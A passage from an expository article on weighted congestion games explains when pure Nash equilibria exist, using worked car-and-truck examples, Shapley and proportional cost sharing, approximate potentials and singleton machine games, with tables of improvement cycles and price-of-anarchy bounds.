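These four outcomes are the only ones, so the game has no equilibrium. The car and the truck prefer different meeting places because the bus changes the ratio of their effects on each other. A similar game with costs of x² also has no equilibrium, but it needs more roads. For example, the car and the truck could meet either on ten roads without the bus or on seven with it. Meeting on the ten roads adds 80 to the car's cost and 100 to the truck's, while meeting on the seven adds 84 and 98.

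### Why two players are easier than three

Harks and Klimm show that a set of continuous cost functions guarantees an equilibrium in every two-player game if and only if every function is monotone and any two nonconstant functions differ only by a constant multiple and an added constant.

Different cost curves can have the same effect as the bus. Suppose that, per unit of size, roads 1 and 4 cost 4.5x and roads 2 and 3 cost x², where x is the load. The car takes roads 1 and 2 or roads 3 and 4, and the truck takes 1 and 3 or 2 and 4, so they always share exactly one road. Sharing a 4.5x road adds 9 to the car's cost and 9 to the truck's, while sharing an x² road adds 8 to the car's and 10 to the truck's. The car therefore does better sharing an x² road and the truck does better sharing a 4.5x road. One of them can always gain by switching, so again there is no equilibrium, although all costs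 rise with load.

A common formula for the delay at a queue in a data network is 1/(u − x), where u is the capacity and x the load. Traffic planners often model travel time as depending on the fourth power of traffic, following the US Bureau of Public Roads. Neither function is affine or exponential, so Harks and Klimm's theorem implies that each allows a three-player game without an equilibrium, even if all links have the same cost function. With two players, fourth-power costs guarantee an equilibrium as long as each road's cost is a multiple of x⁴ plus a constant. Queueing delays guarantee one if all the queues have the same capacity, but not if capacities differ, because the delay curves then have different shapes.

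If costs are positive, the characterisations also hold when players choose routes through a network of one-way links. For links that carry traffic both ways, Harks and Klimm settled the question for two players and for four or more, but the three-player case appears to be still open. Their two-way construction uses four players because it puts a separate background player on each of the two busy stretches, whereas in the one-way construction a single background player travels over both.

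Restricting strategies instead of costs can also guarantee an equilibrium. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond* (2024) cites a theorem by Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking that a game has an equilibrium if costs never fall with load and each player's strategies form the bases of a matroid. For example, a player's strategies could be all sets of three roads from a permitted list, or all sets of links that connect every point of a network without a loop. In these games, a player who isn't playing a best response can always improve by exchanging one resource for another, whereas the car and the truck in the six-road example had to exchange three roads at once. Games in which each player chooses a single resource are even simpler.

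The result for affine costs extends to roads that affect each other, such as streets that meet at a junction. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Resource Graph Games* (2020) shows that an equilibrium always exists for players of different sizes if each road's cost is linear in the loads on all roads, and traffic on road r affects road t as strongly as traffic on t affects r. This symmetry balances the contributions between a player on r and a player on t. The only other costs that guarantee an equilibrium are exponential ones with no interaction between roads. For players of equal size, a road's cost may depend in any way on its own load, but the effects of other roads' loads must still be linear and symmetric.

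### Using the same resource twice

Players may also use a resource more than once. Avni, Kupferman and Tamir study designers who build systems from a shared library of components in *Congestion Games with Multisets of Resources and Applications in Synthesis*. A system may contain several copies of a component, and each component slows down as its total use increases. A player that uses a resource j times incurs a cost of j × c(x), where x is the total number of uses by all players.

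In their example, two players have the same three strategies, aab, bbc and cca. Here aab means using resource a twice and b once, and each use of a resource has a cost equal to its load squared. Suppose player 1 chooses aab and player 2 chooses bbc. Then a has load 2, b has load 3 and c has load 1. Player 1's cost is 2 × 4 + 9 = 17, and player 2's is 2 × 9 + 1 = 19. Player 2 can reduce its cost to 17 by switching to cca, but this raises player 1's cost to 19.

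| Move | Player that moves | Change of strategy | Player 1 pays afterwards | Player 2 pays afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | bbc to cca | 19 | 17 |
| 2 | 1 | aab to bbc | 17 | 19 |
| 3 | 2 | cca to aab | 19 | 17 |
| 4 | 1 | bbc to cca | 17 | 19 |
| 5 | 2 | aab to bbc | 19 | 17 |
| 6 | 1 | cca to aab | 17 | 19 |

Each move lowers the mover's cost from 19 to 17, and after six moves both players are back where they started. If they choose the same strategy, each has a cost of 2 × 16 + 4 = 36 and can lower it by switching. The game therefore has no equilibrium. The cost table in Avni and colleagues' paper gives each pair of 17s and 19s in the opposite order from the paper's text. The calculation above agrees with the text, but the conclusion is the same either way.

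The players are identical, but one uses the shared resource twice and the other uses it once, so they affect each other there as the truck and the car do. Each player's cost would be 9 if the other were absent. The other's presence adds 8 to the cost of the player with one use and 10 to the cost of the player with two. Each player prefers to have one use and can always achieve this by switching.

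Avni and colleagues prove that affine costs still give an exact potential. It is the same as the one for cars and trucks, except that a player's number of uses of each resource replaces its size:

Φ(s) = Σᵣ [½aᵣ(Lᵣ² + Σᵢ uᵢᵣ²) + bᵣLᵣ],

where uᵢᵣ is the number of times player i uses r, and Lᵣ is the total number of uses. In the example, if each use costs the load instead of its square, both players pay 7 when their strategies differ and 10 when they match. Φ is 12 in the outcomes where they differ and 15 in those where they match, so every outcome with different strategies is an equilibrium.

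Rosenthal's dispatcher is also this kind of player, because sending two cabs along a road uses it twice. In that example, only the road from A to C had a cost that wasn't affine. If that cost had been affine too, the game would have had an exact potential and an equilibrium.

Exponential costs no longer guarantee a potential function. If each use in the example costs 2ˣ, a player pays 16 where it paid 17 before, and 18 where it paid 19, so the same six moves form an improvement cycle. The weights for exponential costs depend on a player's size, but here a player's size is effectively 1 on one resource and 2 on another. Harks and colleagues prove that if players' sizes differ between resources, affine costs are the only continuous costs that always give a weighted potential. The same is true if players can choose their own sizes, as when internet users choose both how much data to send and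 which route to use.

The potential for affine costs also limits how inefficient the best equilibrium can be. The total cost on a resource is aLᵣ² + bLᵣ. If a and b are not negative, the resource contributes between half of this amount and all of it to Φ. Some equilibrium then costs at most twice the optimum, by the same argument as for shared building costs. Avni and colleagues prove that the ratio of the best equilibrium's cost to the optimum is always strictly below 2, and construct a game with 17 players in which it exceeds 1.631.

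### Infinitely many small vehicles

A vehicle's own size matters less on a road with heavy traffic. With costs of x² and a load of 100 from other vehicles, the car's cost rises by 408 when the truck arrives, and the truck's rises by 410 when the car arrives. The ratio of these increases is almost 1, compared with 8 to 10 on an otherwise empty road. If each vehicle is a negligible part of the traffic, only the slope of the cost function at the current load matters, so the function no longer has to be affine or exponential.

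*Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players*, by Dupont, Petit and Séguret, studies this limit. Each player adds some amount ψ to a road's load, and all users of the road bear the same congestion cost. A player with a larger ψ affects others more than they affect that player, which rules out an exact potential. But if there is only one kind of contribution, we can multiply each player's cost by their own ψ without changing anyone's best response. One player's effect on another is then the slope of the road's cost times the product of their contributions, which is the same in both directions. The game therefore has a weighted potential for any continuous cost function.

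Rescaling costs does not work in general if players contribute to congestion in several ways. Suppose a truck causes as much delay as two cars on a flat road, but as much as five on a steep road. To balance the effects, we would have to multiply the truck's costs relative to the car's by 2 on the flat road and by 5 on the steep one. The truck can have only one weight, so no rescaling works for both roads. If the truck counted for the same number of cars on every road, the two kinds of contribution would reduce to one.

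The game can have an equilibrium even without a potential. Dupont and colleagues add a random amount to each player's cost of each resource, prove that an equilibrium exists with this noise, and then let the noise shrink to zero. The limit gives a pure equilibrium if the congestion costs satisfy some continuity conditions and almost no players are exactly indifferent between two resources. The equilibrium is also essentially unique if costs depend on a finite number of totals, such as the number of vehicles at a charging station and the energy they need, and never fall when any of these totals rises. By contrast, a few large players may have no equilibrium even if costs always rise with load, as the six-road example shows.

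### Approximate potentials

When an exact equilibrium may not exist, we can look for an outcome where no player gains much by switching. An outcome is an α-approximate equilibrium if no player can reduce its cost by more than a factor of α, so α = 1 gives an ordinary equilibrium. In the six-move cycle above, players could only cut their costs from 19 to 17, so every outcome in the cycle is an approximate equilibrium with α = 19/17, or about 1.12.

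One way to find an approximate equilibrium is to change the costs slightly so that any two players on a road raise each other's cost equally. *ρ/(1−ε)-approximate pure Nash equilibria algorithms for weighted congestion games and their runtimes* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses a method by Caragiannis and co-authors for costs that are polynomials with nonnegative coefficients. For costs of x², it replaces L² on each road with L² + Σdᵢ², summing over the road's users. On an otherwise empty road, the car's cost is then 2 alone and 14 with the truck, while the truck's is 16 alone and 28 with the car, so each raises the other's cost by 12. In general, players i and j raise each other's cost by 2dᵢdⱼ(T + dᵢ + dⱼ), where T is the load from others, so the new game has an exact potential.

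The new cost is between L² and 2L², so a player's original cost is never higher than its new cost. At an equilibrium of the new game, switching would not lower a player's new cost, and the new cost after a switch is at most twice the original cost after that switch. No player can therefore cut its original cost by more than half by switching, so the outcome is a 2-approximate equilibrium of the original game. For polynomials of degree d, the same method gives a factor of d! (d factorial), which is 6 for cubic costs and 24 for fourth powers.

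A smaller factor is possible with a function that tracks the original costs only approximately. Giannakopoulos and Poças (2022), in *A Unifying Approximate Potential for Weighted Congestion Games*, assign each road a value that depends on its users. Suppose that when a player joins a road, this value always rises by between A and B times that player's cost there. Let Φ be the sum of these values over all roads, each divided by that road's A. When a player switches, Φ falls by at least the player's old cost on the roads it leaves, and rises by at most B/A times the player's new cost on the roads it joins. If α is the largest B/A on any road, every move that cuts the mover's cost by more than a factor of α lowers Φ. No player can make such a move from an outcome with the lowest Φ, so that outcome is an α-approximate equilibrium. Players who make only such moves must also eventually stop.

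For each road, Giannakopoulos and Poças use the integral of the cost function from zero to the current load, plus a correction for each user's cost when alone. For costs of x², this is L³/3 + Σdᵢ³/6. When a player of size d joins a road with load x, the value rises by

d(x² + xd + ½d²),

and the player pays

d(x² + 2xd + d²).

The increase is always between half the player's cost and the full cost, so the factor is 2. Without the correction, the last term in the first expression would be ⅓d², and the factor would be 3.

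The same function bounds the total cost of an approximate equilibrium. In the table, the polynomials have nonnegative coefficients and degree at most d, where d is at least 1. A concave cost function rises at a constant or decreasing rate. Each row describes an outcome that always exists.

| Cost functions | α | Total cost compared with the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | d | At most 1 + 1/d times |
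| Polynomials | d + 1 | Equal |
| Concave and never falling | 3/2 | At most 3 times |
| Concave and never falling | 2 | At most 2 times |
| Sums of polynomials and concave functions | d | At most 2 + 1/d times |

The results for polynomials match those in *On approximate pure Nash equilibria in weighted congestion games with polynomial latencies* (2019). Giannakopoulos and Poças also review how far such guarantees could improve. For polynomials, Christodoulou and colleagues showed that the smallest factor that works for all games grows at least roughly as fast as the square root of d, which leaves a wide gap between this lower bound and d. For general costs, every game with n players has an n-approximate equilibrium, which is close to the best possible guarantee.

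An approximate equilibrium can still be hard to find. *PLS-complete problems with lexicographic cost functions* (2025) proves that finding one is PLS-complete for any fixed approximation factor above 1 in congestion games with general costs, even if all players have the same size.

Ren and colleagues avoid this difficulty by limiting the degree of the polynomials, the ratio between their positive coefficients and the range of player sizes. Under these limits, players who make sufficiently large improvements reach an approximate equilibrium after a number of moves that grows at most polynomially with the size of the game. If sizes range from 1 to W, α can be as close as desired to

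2W(d + 1) / (2W + d + 1).

For quadratic costs and vehicles with sizes between 1 and 2, this factor is 12/7, or about 1.71. Players can therefore reach an outcome where no player can cut their own cost by much more than 42 percent. As W grows, the factor approaches d + 1, which is 3 for quadratic costs.

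## Splitting a cost among users of different sizes

The cars and trucks in the earlier examples divided each road's total cost in proportion to their sizes. We can change the rule for dividing each cost while keeping the game's resources, strategies and total costs the same. Some rules give the game a potential whatever the costs are, while others can leave it without an equilibrium even if every resource has a fixed price.

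Suppose a link costs 6 no matter who uses it, and two users have sizes 1 and 2. Either would pay 6 alone. If they split the cost in proportion to size, the small user pays 2 and the large user pays 4. The large user's arrival then saves the small user 4, while the small user's arrival saves the large user only 2. If they split the cost equally, each saves the other 3, so contributions balance.

The imbalance of 4 to 2 does not by itself rule out a weighted potential, because dividing the small user's costs by 2 removes it. But suppose a third user, of size 1, is already on the link. Under proportional shares, the large user's arrival cuts the small user's share from 3 to 1.5, and the small user's arrival cuts the large user's share from 4 to 3. The ratio of the savings is now 1.5 instead of 2. If all three users can join and leave the link independently, no fixed weights equalize the savings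 both with and without the third user, so the game has no weighted potential. Under equal shares, both savings are 1 when the third user is present.

### Proportional shares with two players and with three

Anshelevich and colleagues show that proportional shares always give a weighted potential if at most two players can use any one link. When players of sizes d₁ and d₂ share a link with price c, they save c × d₂/(d₁ + d₂) and c × d₁/(d₁ + d₂) respectively. If we multiply each player's costs by that player's size, both savings become c × d₁d₂/(d₁ + d₂). The link in the example contributes 6 to the potential when only the small user is there, 12 when only the large one is, and 14 when both are. Whichever user joins second raises the potential by their cost times their size, which is 2 for the small user, who pays 2, and 8 for the large user, who pays 4.

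Every two-player game with proportional shares therefore has an equilibrium. If the players have sizes 1 and w, with w at least 1, the best equilibrium costs at most 1 + 1/(1 + w) times the optimum.

With three players, there may be no equilibrium. In an example from *Network Design with Weighted Players* (Chen and Roughgarden, 2007), players of sizes 4, 1 and 2 start from different places and want to reach the same destination. With the paper's prices scaled up, a left link costs 77 and a right link costs 83. Both lead to a common link that costs 70 and ends at the destination.

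| Player | Size | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4 | Private link for 117.3 | Left link, common link |
| Medium | 2 | Private link for 102.5 | Right link, common link |
| Small | 1 | Connecting link for 9, left link, common link | Right link, common link |

At the start, the small player goes left and the other two use their private links.

| Player who moves | New route | Cost before | Cost after |
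|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Right | 156 | 153 |
| Medium | Right | 102.5 | 102 |
| Large | Left | 117.3 | 117 |
| Small | Left | 37.67 | 34.4 |
| Medium | Private | 103 | 102.5 |
| Large | Private | 117.6 | 117.3 |

The small player draws the medium player onto the right link, and together they make the common link cheap enough for the large player. The small player then leaves to share the left link with the large one. The medium player, now alone on the right link, returns to the private one. This raises the large player's share of the common link's cost, so the large player leaves too, and everyone is back at the start. In the game's only two other outcomes, the medium player can gain by switching.

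The players can be almost equal in size, since the construction works with sizes 1, w and w² for any w above 1. It also works when links carry traffic both ways, provided the same large amount is added to the price of the first link on every route to keep players from taking detours through each other's starting points.

The different starting points matter. Anshelevich and colleagues prove that best responses lead to an equilibrium if all players have the same origin and destination. All players then choose from the same routes, and each route has the same cost per unit of size for everyone who uses it. If we list these costs from lowest to highest, each best response lowers the list in dictionary order, so play must end.

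Even when an equilibrium exists, it can be expensive. In another example from Anshelevich and colleagues, the players have sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each can pay 1/2 for a private link or share a common link that costs 1. The largest player is bigger than all the others combined, so its share of the common link is always more than 1/2, and it switches to its private link. The next largest then does the same, and so on down to the smallest. With ten players, the only equilibrium costs 5, although they could all share the common link for 1. Under equal splitting, the best equilibrium for ten players never costs more than about 2.9 times the optimum.

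Chen and Roughgarden also bound how far from stable the players may have to remain. If the smallest player has size 1 and the largest has size w, there is always an α-approximate equilibrium with α of the order of log w, but some games have no such equilibrium with α of a lower order than log w / log log w. If α may be of the order of the logarithm of the players' total size, some α-approximate equilibrium costs at most a constant times the optimum.

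### The Shapley value

The Shapley value charges each user its average added cost over all orders of arrival. If C(S) is the total cost of a resource when S is its set of users, user i pays

xᵢ(S) = Σ_T [|T|! (|S| − |T| − 1)! / |S|!] × [C(T+i) − C(T)],

where T ranges over all groups of users in S that do not include i, and |T| is the number of users in T. The first factor is the fraction of orders in which exactly the users in T arrive before i.

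On a link with a fixed price, the first user to arrive adds the whole price and the others add nothing. Each user comes first in the same number of arrival orders, so the Shapley value splits the price equally, regardless of size. When a road's total cost depends on the users' sizes, their shares do too. Suppose a car of size 1 and a truck of size 2 use a road that costs x² per unit of size, where x is the total size of the vehicles on it. The total cost is 1 with the car alone, 8 with the truck alone and 27 with both. The car adds 1 if it arrives first and 19 if it arrives second, so its share is the average, 10. The truck adds 8 or 26, so its share is 17. Each vehicle's arrival therefore raises the other's cost by 9. Under proportional shares, the truck would raise the car's cost by 8 and the car would raise the truck's by 10.

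To see why Shapley shares always balance, we can write any cost function as a sum of pieces, each of which belongs to a group of users and counts only when the whole group is present. In the road example, the car's piece is 1, the truck's is 8, and the pair's is 18. Pieces can be negative. For a link that costs 6, each user has a piece of 6, each pair has a piece of −6, and each trio has a piece of 6.

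A group's piece is added to the total cost when the group's last member arrives. Across all arrival orders, each member is last equally often, so the Shapley value divides the piece equally within the group. When user j joins a resource, user i's share changes only through the pieces of groups containing both users. Since i and j receive equal parts of these pieces, i's arrival changes j's share by the same amount. Because contributions balance in this way, the game has an exact potential for any resources and strategies.

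No other rule both balances contributions and collects exactly the total cost. Under any such rule, a lone user must pay the full cost. Now suppose we know the shares in every group smaller than S. Balanced contributions require

xᵢ(S) − xⱼ(S) = xᵢ(S without j) − xⱼ(S without i).

We know the right-hand side, so we know the difference between any two users' shares in S. These shares add up to C(S), so only one set is possible. This result goes back to Myerson (1980).

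Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell reached the same rule in 1989 by starting from a potential. Suppose each user's share is P(S) − P(S without i) for some function P that is zero for the empty group. If the shares add up to C(S), then

P(S) = [C(S) + Σᵢ P(S without i)] / |S|.

This determines P one group size at a time. For the link that costs 6, P is 6 with one user, 6 + 3 = 9 with two and 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 with three, the same sums as in Rosenthal's potential.

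### Shares that increase with size

In *Restoring Pure Equilibria to Weighted Congestion Games*, Kollias and Roughgarden propose replacing proportional shares with Shapley shares. On roads, where the total cost depends on the vehicles' sizes, they use the ordinary Shapley value. On links with a fixed price, the ordinary value would charge large and small users the same, so they use the weighted Shapley value, which gives some orders of arrival more weight than others.

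They choose the last user to arrive at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to size, then repeat this with the remaining users to fill the order from back to front. Large users therefore tend to arrive early, and the first user to arrive pays the full price. With sizes 1 and 2, the large user arrives first with probability 2/3, so it pays 4 of the 6 on average. The next table compares the three rules. Each pair of savings lists first what the small user saves when the large user joins, then what the large user saves when the small user joins.

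| Rule | Shares, sizes 1 and 2 | Savings | Shares, sizes 1, 2 and 1 | Savings with the third user present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2, 4 | 4 and 2 | 1.5, 3, 1.5 | 1.5 and 1 |
| Shapley | 3, 3 | 3 and 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Weighted Shapley | 2, 4 | 4 and 2 | 1.4, 3.2, 1.4 | 1.6 and 0.8 |

Weighted Shapley shares keep the ratio at 2 whether or not the third user is there. The rule divides every piece of the cost in proportion to fixed weights, here 1 divided by each user's size, so any two users always affect each other in the same ratio. This fixed ratio gives the game a weighted potential.

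Kollias and Roughgarden describe that potential with random numbers. Each user draws a number from an exponential distribution whose mean is the user's size. A user's share is the link's price times the probability that this user has the highest number, and the potential is the price times the expected highest number. When a user of size d joins, the highest number changes only if the new user's number exceeds it. In that case it rises by d on average, because the exponential distribution is memoryless. The potential therefore rises by d times the new user's share. With sizes 1 and 2 and a price of 6, the potential is 14, which matches the two-player example above.

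The comparison also explains why proportional shares sometimes work. They equal Shapley shares on roads with affine costs, and weighted Shapley shares on fixed-price links with at most two users. They are also weighted Shapley shares on roads with exponential costs, where fixed weights again balance contributions.

Chen and Roughgarden call proportional shares "Shapley cost shares", and the slides *NP hardness* use "weighted Shapley cost-sharing". These names can be misleading because proportional and Shapley shares of a fixed price are both equal shares if all players have the same size, but differ with three players of different sizes. Chen and Roughgarden's "weighted Shapley network design games" include the example above, which has no equilibrium.

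### The effect on total cost

Shapley shares guarantee an equilibrium on roads, but the worst equilibrium can have a higher total cost than under proportional shares. Kollias and Roughgarden compare the worst equilibrium's total cost with the optimum when the cost per unit of size is a polynomial with nonnegative coefficients. The table gives the highest possible ratio of the first to the second. The figures for proportional shares cover only games that have an equilibrium.

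| Degree of the polynomial | Proportional shares | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| 2 | 9.91 | 12.63 |
| 3 | 47.8 | 101.6 |
| 4 | 277 | 1,118 |

For links with fixed prices, the change lowers the cost of the best equilibrium in the worst case. Suppose n players join a link that costs 1, one at a time from smallest to largest, and each pays its weighted Shapley share on arrival. The sum of these payments is the highest possible ratio of the best equilibrium's cost to the optimal cost. For sizes 1, 1 and 2, the ratio is 1 + 1/2 + 8/15, or about 2.03. As with equal splitting, we can approach this ratio by giving each player a private link priced at its payment on arrival and adding a common link that costs slightly more than 1.

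If the players' sizes differ by at most a constant factor, the ratio grows only as fast as log n, whereas under proportional shares it can grow as fast as n. With sizes 1, 2, …, n, the ratio grows no faster than the square root of n. The ratio approaches n when the sizes are extremely spread out. The worst equilibrium can still cost n times the optimum, no matter how the players divide the prices.

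The earlier argument for equal splitting does not prove this bound, because the weighted potential can differ greatly from the total cost. Kollias and Roughgarden start from the cheapest outcome and let the players switch, largest first, to their routes in the outcome with the lowest potential. The changes in the movers' own costs add up to zero or less. Total cost can therefore rise only because the remaining users must cover the shares that movers paid on their old links. This increase is largest when every player leaves its old links for previously unused ones.

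In *Network Cost-Sharing without Anonymity*, Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2015) consider ordinary Shapley shares when a link's cost depends on exactly who uses it. They assume that an extra user never lowers the cost, and adds no more to the cost of a group than to that of a smaller group within it. The outcome with the lowest potential then costs at most H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times the optimum, as under equal splitting, because the potential on a link is the sum of each user's share on arrival. In a random order, the k-th user to arrive is equally likely to be any of the first k, whose shares add up to at most the link's final cost C. The k-th user therefore pays at most C/k on average.

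The factor can be much smaller for some cost functions. If a link's cost is the square root of its users' total size, the outcome that minimizes the potential has a total cost of at most twice the optimum, however many players there are.

### Rules that guarantee an equilibrium

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues determine which rules guarantee an equilibrium in every game of a broad class. They fix a finite set of at least two players and a set of functions, each giving the total cost or revenue for every group of users. A game can have any finite number of resources, at least two, each with one of these functions. Each player's strategies can be any sets of resources.

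The rule for dividing a resource's cost or revenue may depend only on the resource's function and on which players use it, so resources with the same function must use the same rule. Only those players receive a share, and each player's total is the sum of its shares. The shares do not have to cover the full cost or add up to the full revenue.

The theorem is that every game in the class has a pure equilibrium if and only if the cost-sharing rules are generalized weighted Shapley values with the same weights and ranks for every resource. If the total a rule collects differs from the cost, the Shapley value applies to that total.

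A generalized weighted Shapley value gives each player a rank as well as a weight, and divides each piece only among the highest-ranked members of its group. Suppose user 2 outranks user 1 on the link that costs 6. The pair's piece of −6 then goes entirely to user 2, so user 1 always pays 6 and user 2 pays nothing when user 1 also uses the link.

Under such a rule, players never affect the costs of those ranked below them. The potential is a list of numbers, one for each rank, starting with the lowest. An improving move lowers the number for the mover's rank and leaves the earlier numbers unchanged. It therefore lowers the list in dictionary order, so every sequence of improving moves ends.

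Rules that don't collect exactly the cost can also satisfy the theorem. The marginal contribution rule charges each user the amount by which the total cost would fall if that user left. On a link that costs 6, a lone user pays 6 and two or more users pay nothing. The total cost is an exact potential, so the cheapest outcome is an equilibrium, but the payments do not cover the cost of shared links. This rule is easier to compute than the Shapley value because each user's charge requires only two values of the cost function, while calculating Shapley shares directly requires a number of values that grows exponentially with the number of users.

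Chen and co-authors and Marden and Wierman had earlier studied only rules that collect exactly the cost or pay out exactly the revenue. They showed that one particular function, a fixed amount whenever anyone uses the resource, forces the rule to be a generalized weighted Shapley value. That left open whether a designer who knows the actual costs might have other options. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues show that the designer has no other options for any set of functions, if the guarantee has to cover the whole class.

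### From an imbalance to a cycle

These rules were already known to guarantee an equilibrium. To prove the converse, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues build, for every other kind of rule, a game that has no equilibrium. We illustrate their method with links that cost 6 each, which users split in proportion to their sizes. Users 1, 2 and 3 have sizes 1, 2 and 1. We arrange 14 of these links in four blocks.

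| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 links | 5 links, also used by user 3 |
| Bottom | 5 links, also used by user 3 | 2 links |

User 1 takes all the links in either the top row or the bottom row. User 2 takes all the links in either the left column or the right column. They always meet in exactly one block. When they meet on two links without user 3, user 1 saves 2 × 4 = 8 and user 2 saves 2 × 2 = 4. When they meet on five links with user 3, user 1 saves 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 and user 2 saves 5 × 1 = 5.

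User 1 therefore pays 19 when the two users meet in a two-link block and 19.5 when they meet in a five-link block, while user 2 pays 28 and 27. User 1 prefers the two-link blocks and user 2 the five-link blocks. Whichever kind of block they meet in, one of them can gain by switching, so play cycles as in matching pennies.

The pieces of the cost also show the fault. Under proportional shares, users 1 and 2 receive −4 and −2 of their pair's piece, a ratio of 2. They receive 2.5 and 1 of the trio's piece, a ratio of 2.5. Whenever the ratios differ like this, we can choose the numbers of links so that the two users want to meet in different places.

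The full proof rules out other violations in similar ways. Users who belong to no group with a nonzero piece must pay nothing and must not affect the others' shares. The rule must divide each piece separately and give no one a negative fraction. The ratio between two players' fractions must be the same in every piece they share, and these ratios must be consistent around any ring of players. For example, if player 1's fraction is always twice player 2's, and player 2's is always twice player 3's, then player 3's cannot be twice player 1's. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues show that fractions that meet all these conditions come from a single system of weights and ranks.

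The theorem does not rule out an equilibrium under a different rule in one fixed game. For example, games with proportional shares have an equilibrium when all players have the same origin and destination. Marden and Wierman give another rule that works in a coverage game where each player can select only one resource. The theorem's proof depends on being free to copy resources and choose strategies, and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues leave open how much of this freedom is necessary.

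### Payments from a fixed budget

A variant of the Shapley value can fail even when each player only decides whether to take part. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, study a platform that pays contributors from a budget B. If the group S takes part, the platform gains a value v(S). Agent i has a participation cost cᵢ and receives

B × φᵢ(S) / v(S),

where φᵢ(S) is i's Shapley value for v. Since the Shapley values add up to v(S), this normalized rule always pays out the whole budget.

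In their example, with the numbers scaled up, the budget is 780 and the four agents' costs are 195, 130, 156 and 260. Alone, the agents would bring values of 20, 17, 48 and 41, but overlaps reduce the total value by 2 if agents 1 and 2 both take part, by 5 for agents 2 and 3, by 10 for agents 2 and 4, and by 31 for agents 3 and 4. An agent's Shapley value is the value it would bring alone minus half of each overlap with another participant.

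| Taking part | Total value | Next move | Mover's payment when taking part | Mover's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 68 | Agent 2 joins | 135 | 130 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 78 | Agent 1 leaves | 190 | 195 |
| 2, 3 | 60 | Agent 4 joins | 266.5 | 260 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 60 | Agent 2 leaves | 123.5 | 130 |
| 3, 4 | 58 | Agent 1 joins | 200 | 195 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 78 | Agent 4 leaves | 255 | 260 |

After six moves, agents 1 and 3 are again the only participants. Agent 3 always gains by taking part. Agent 1 joins if agent 3 is alone and leaves if all four take part. The game therefore has no equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues show that such examples exist no matter how small each agent's cost is compared with the budget.

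The game has no potential because payments are divided by v(S). Suppose the platform instead paid a fixed 10 per unit of Shapley value. With agent 3 taking part, agents 1 and 2 would each reduce the other's payment by 10, and in general any two agents would change each other's payments by equal amounts. Each agent's participation cost depends only on its own choice, so the game would have an exact potential. Participation by agents 2 and 3 alone would be an equilibrium, because agent 4 would receive only 205 for joining them.

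Under the normalized rule, the payment per unit is 780/v(S), which is 10 when the total value is 78 and 13 when it is 60. Agent 4 therefore receives 266.5 and joins. Agents 1 and 2 now reduce each other's payments by unequal amounts, about 39 for agent 1 and 53.5 for agent 2.

Dividing by v(S) need not rule out every kind of potential, however. Anagnostides and colleagues also consider paying each participant B × [v(S) − v(S without i)] / v(S), which is based on marginal contributions. They assume that every cost is below B, that an extra agent never lowers the value, and that it adds no more to a large group than to a smaller group within it. Joining S is then profitable exactly when

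(1 − cᵢ/B) × v(S+i) > v(S).

The product of v(S) and the factors 1 − cᵢ/B for all participants i therefore rises with every profitable move, except when an agent leaves a group whose value is zero. Such a move keeps the product at zero but lowers the participants' total cost, so it cannot be part of a cycle, and every sequence of profitable moves must end.

This works because the payment divides a change in v by v. The Shapley value is a change in Hart and Mas-Colell's function P, and dividing it by v does not allow the same rearrangement. In the example, the marginal contribution rule has an equilibrium in which agents 1 and 3 take part and agent 2 does not, because agent 2 would receive only 100 for joining them.

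If each cost is a small fraction of the budget, every equilibrium under the marginal contribution rule gives the platform at least about half the value of the best group whose costs fit within the budget. If agents keep adjusting their choices with standard learning algorithms, the platform's average value eventually reaches at least about the same level under either rule, even when the game with Shapley payments has no pure equilibrium.

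## Jobs that each choose one machine

Players who share link prices in proportion to their sizes may have no equilibrium when they choose routes through a network. If each player chooses a single link instead, an equilibrium always exists, because the price per unit of size falls with load on every link. Players who each choose a single link also have an equilibrium if costs rise with load on every link. The cost functions can otherwise have any shape, whereas for cars and trucks on longer routes they have to be affine or exponential.

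In a singleton game, every strategy is a single resource. The usual example is a set of jobs of different sizes that each choose one machine, where some machines may be unavailable to some jobs. A job of size d on machine r with load x has cost d × cᵣ(x), so a job benefits from moving exactly when the move lowers its unit cost cᵣ(x).

### When all costs rise

Suppose jobs 1, 2 and 3, named for their sizes, each choose between machine A, with a unit cost of x², and machine B, with a unit cost of 5x. All three start on A.

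| Move | Jobs on A | Jobs on B | Mover's unit cost | All unit costs, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | – | – | 36, 36, 36 |
| Job 1 goes to B | 2, 3 | 1 | 36 to 5 | 25, 25, 5 |
| Job 3 goes to B | 2 | 1, 3 | 25 to 20 | 20, 20, 4 |
| Job 1 returns to A | 1, 2 | 3 | 20 to 9 | 15, 9, 9 |

The last outcome is an equilibrium. Job 3 would have a unit cost of 36 on A, and jobs 1 and 2 would have unit costs of 20 and 25 on B.

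We can compare the lists in the last column in dictionary order, by the first entry at which they differ. Every move lowers the list in this order, although the second move raises job 1's unit cost from 5 to 20.

If no machine's unit cost falls as its load rises, each move that lowers the moving job's unit cost also lowers the list of all jobs' unit costs, sorted from highest to lowest, at the first place where the list changes. Suppose a job moves from machine a to machine b and its unit cost drops from v to something lower. The move doesn't affect jobs with a unit cost above v, because they are on neither machine: the unit cost on a was v, and the unit cost on b is below v even after the job arrives. The jobs left on a have a unit cost of at most v, because the load there has fallen, and every job on b is now below v. No job's unit cost rises to v, and the moving job's falls below it, so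 the first entry that changes is lower than before.

The proof requires all jobs on a machine to have the same unit cost. If players have their own cost functions, best responses can cycle even when all jobs are the same size. *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) gives an example with three players.

### When all costs fall

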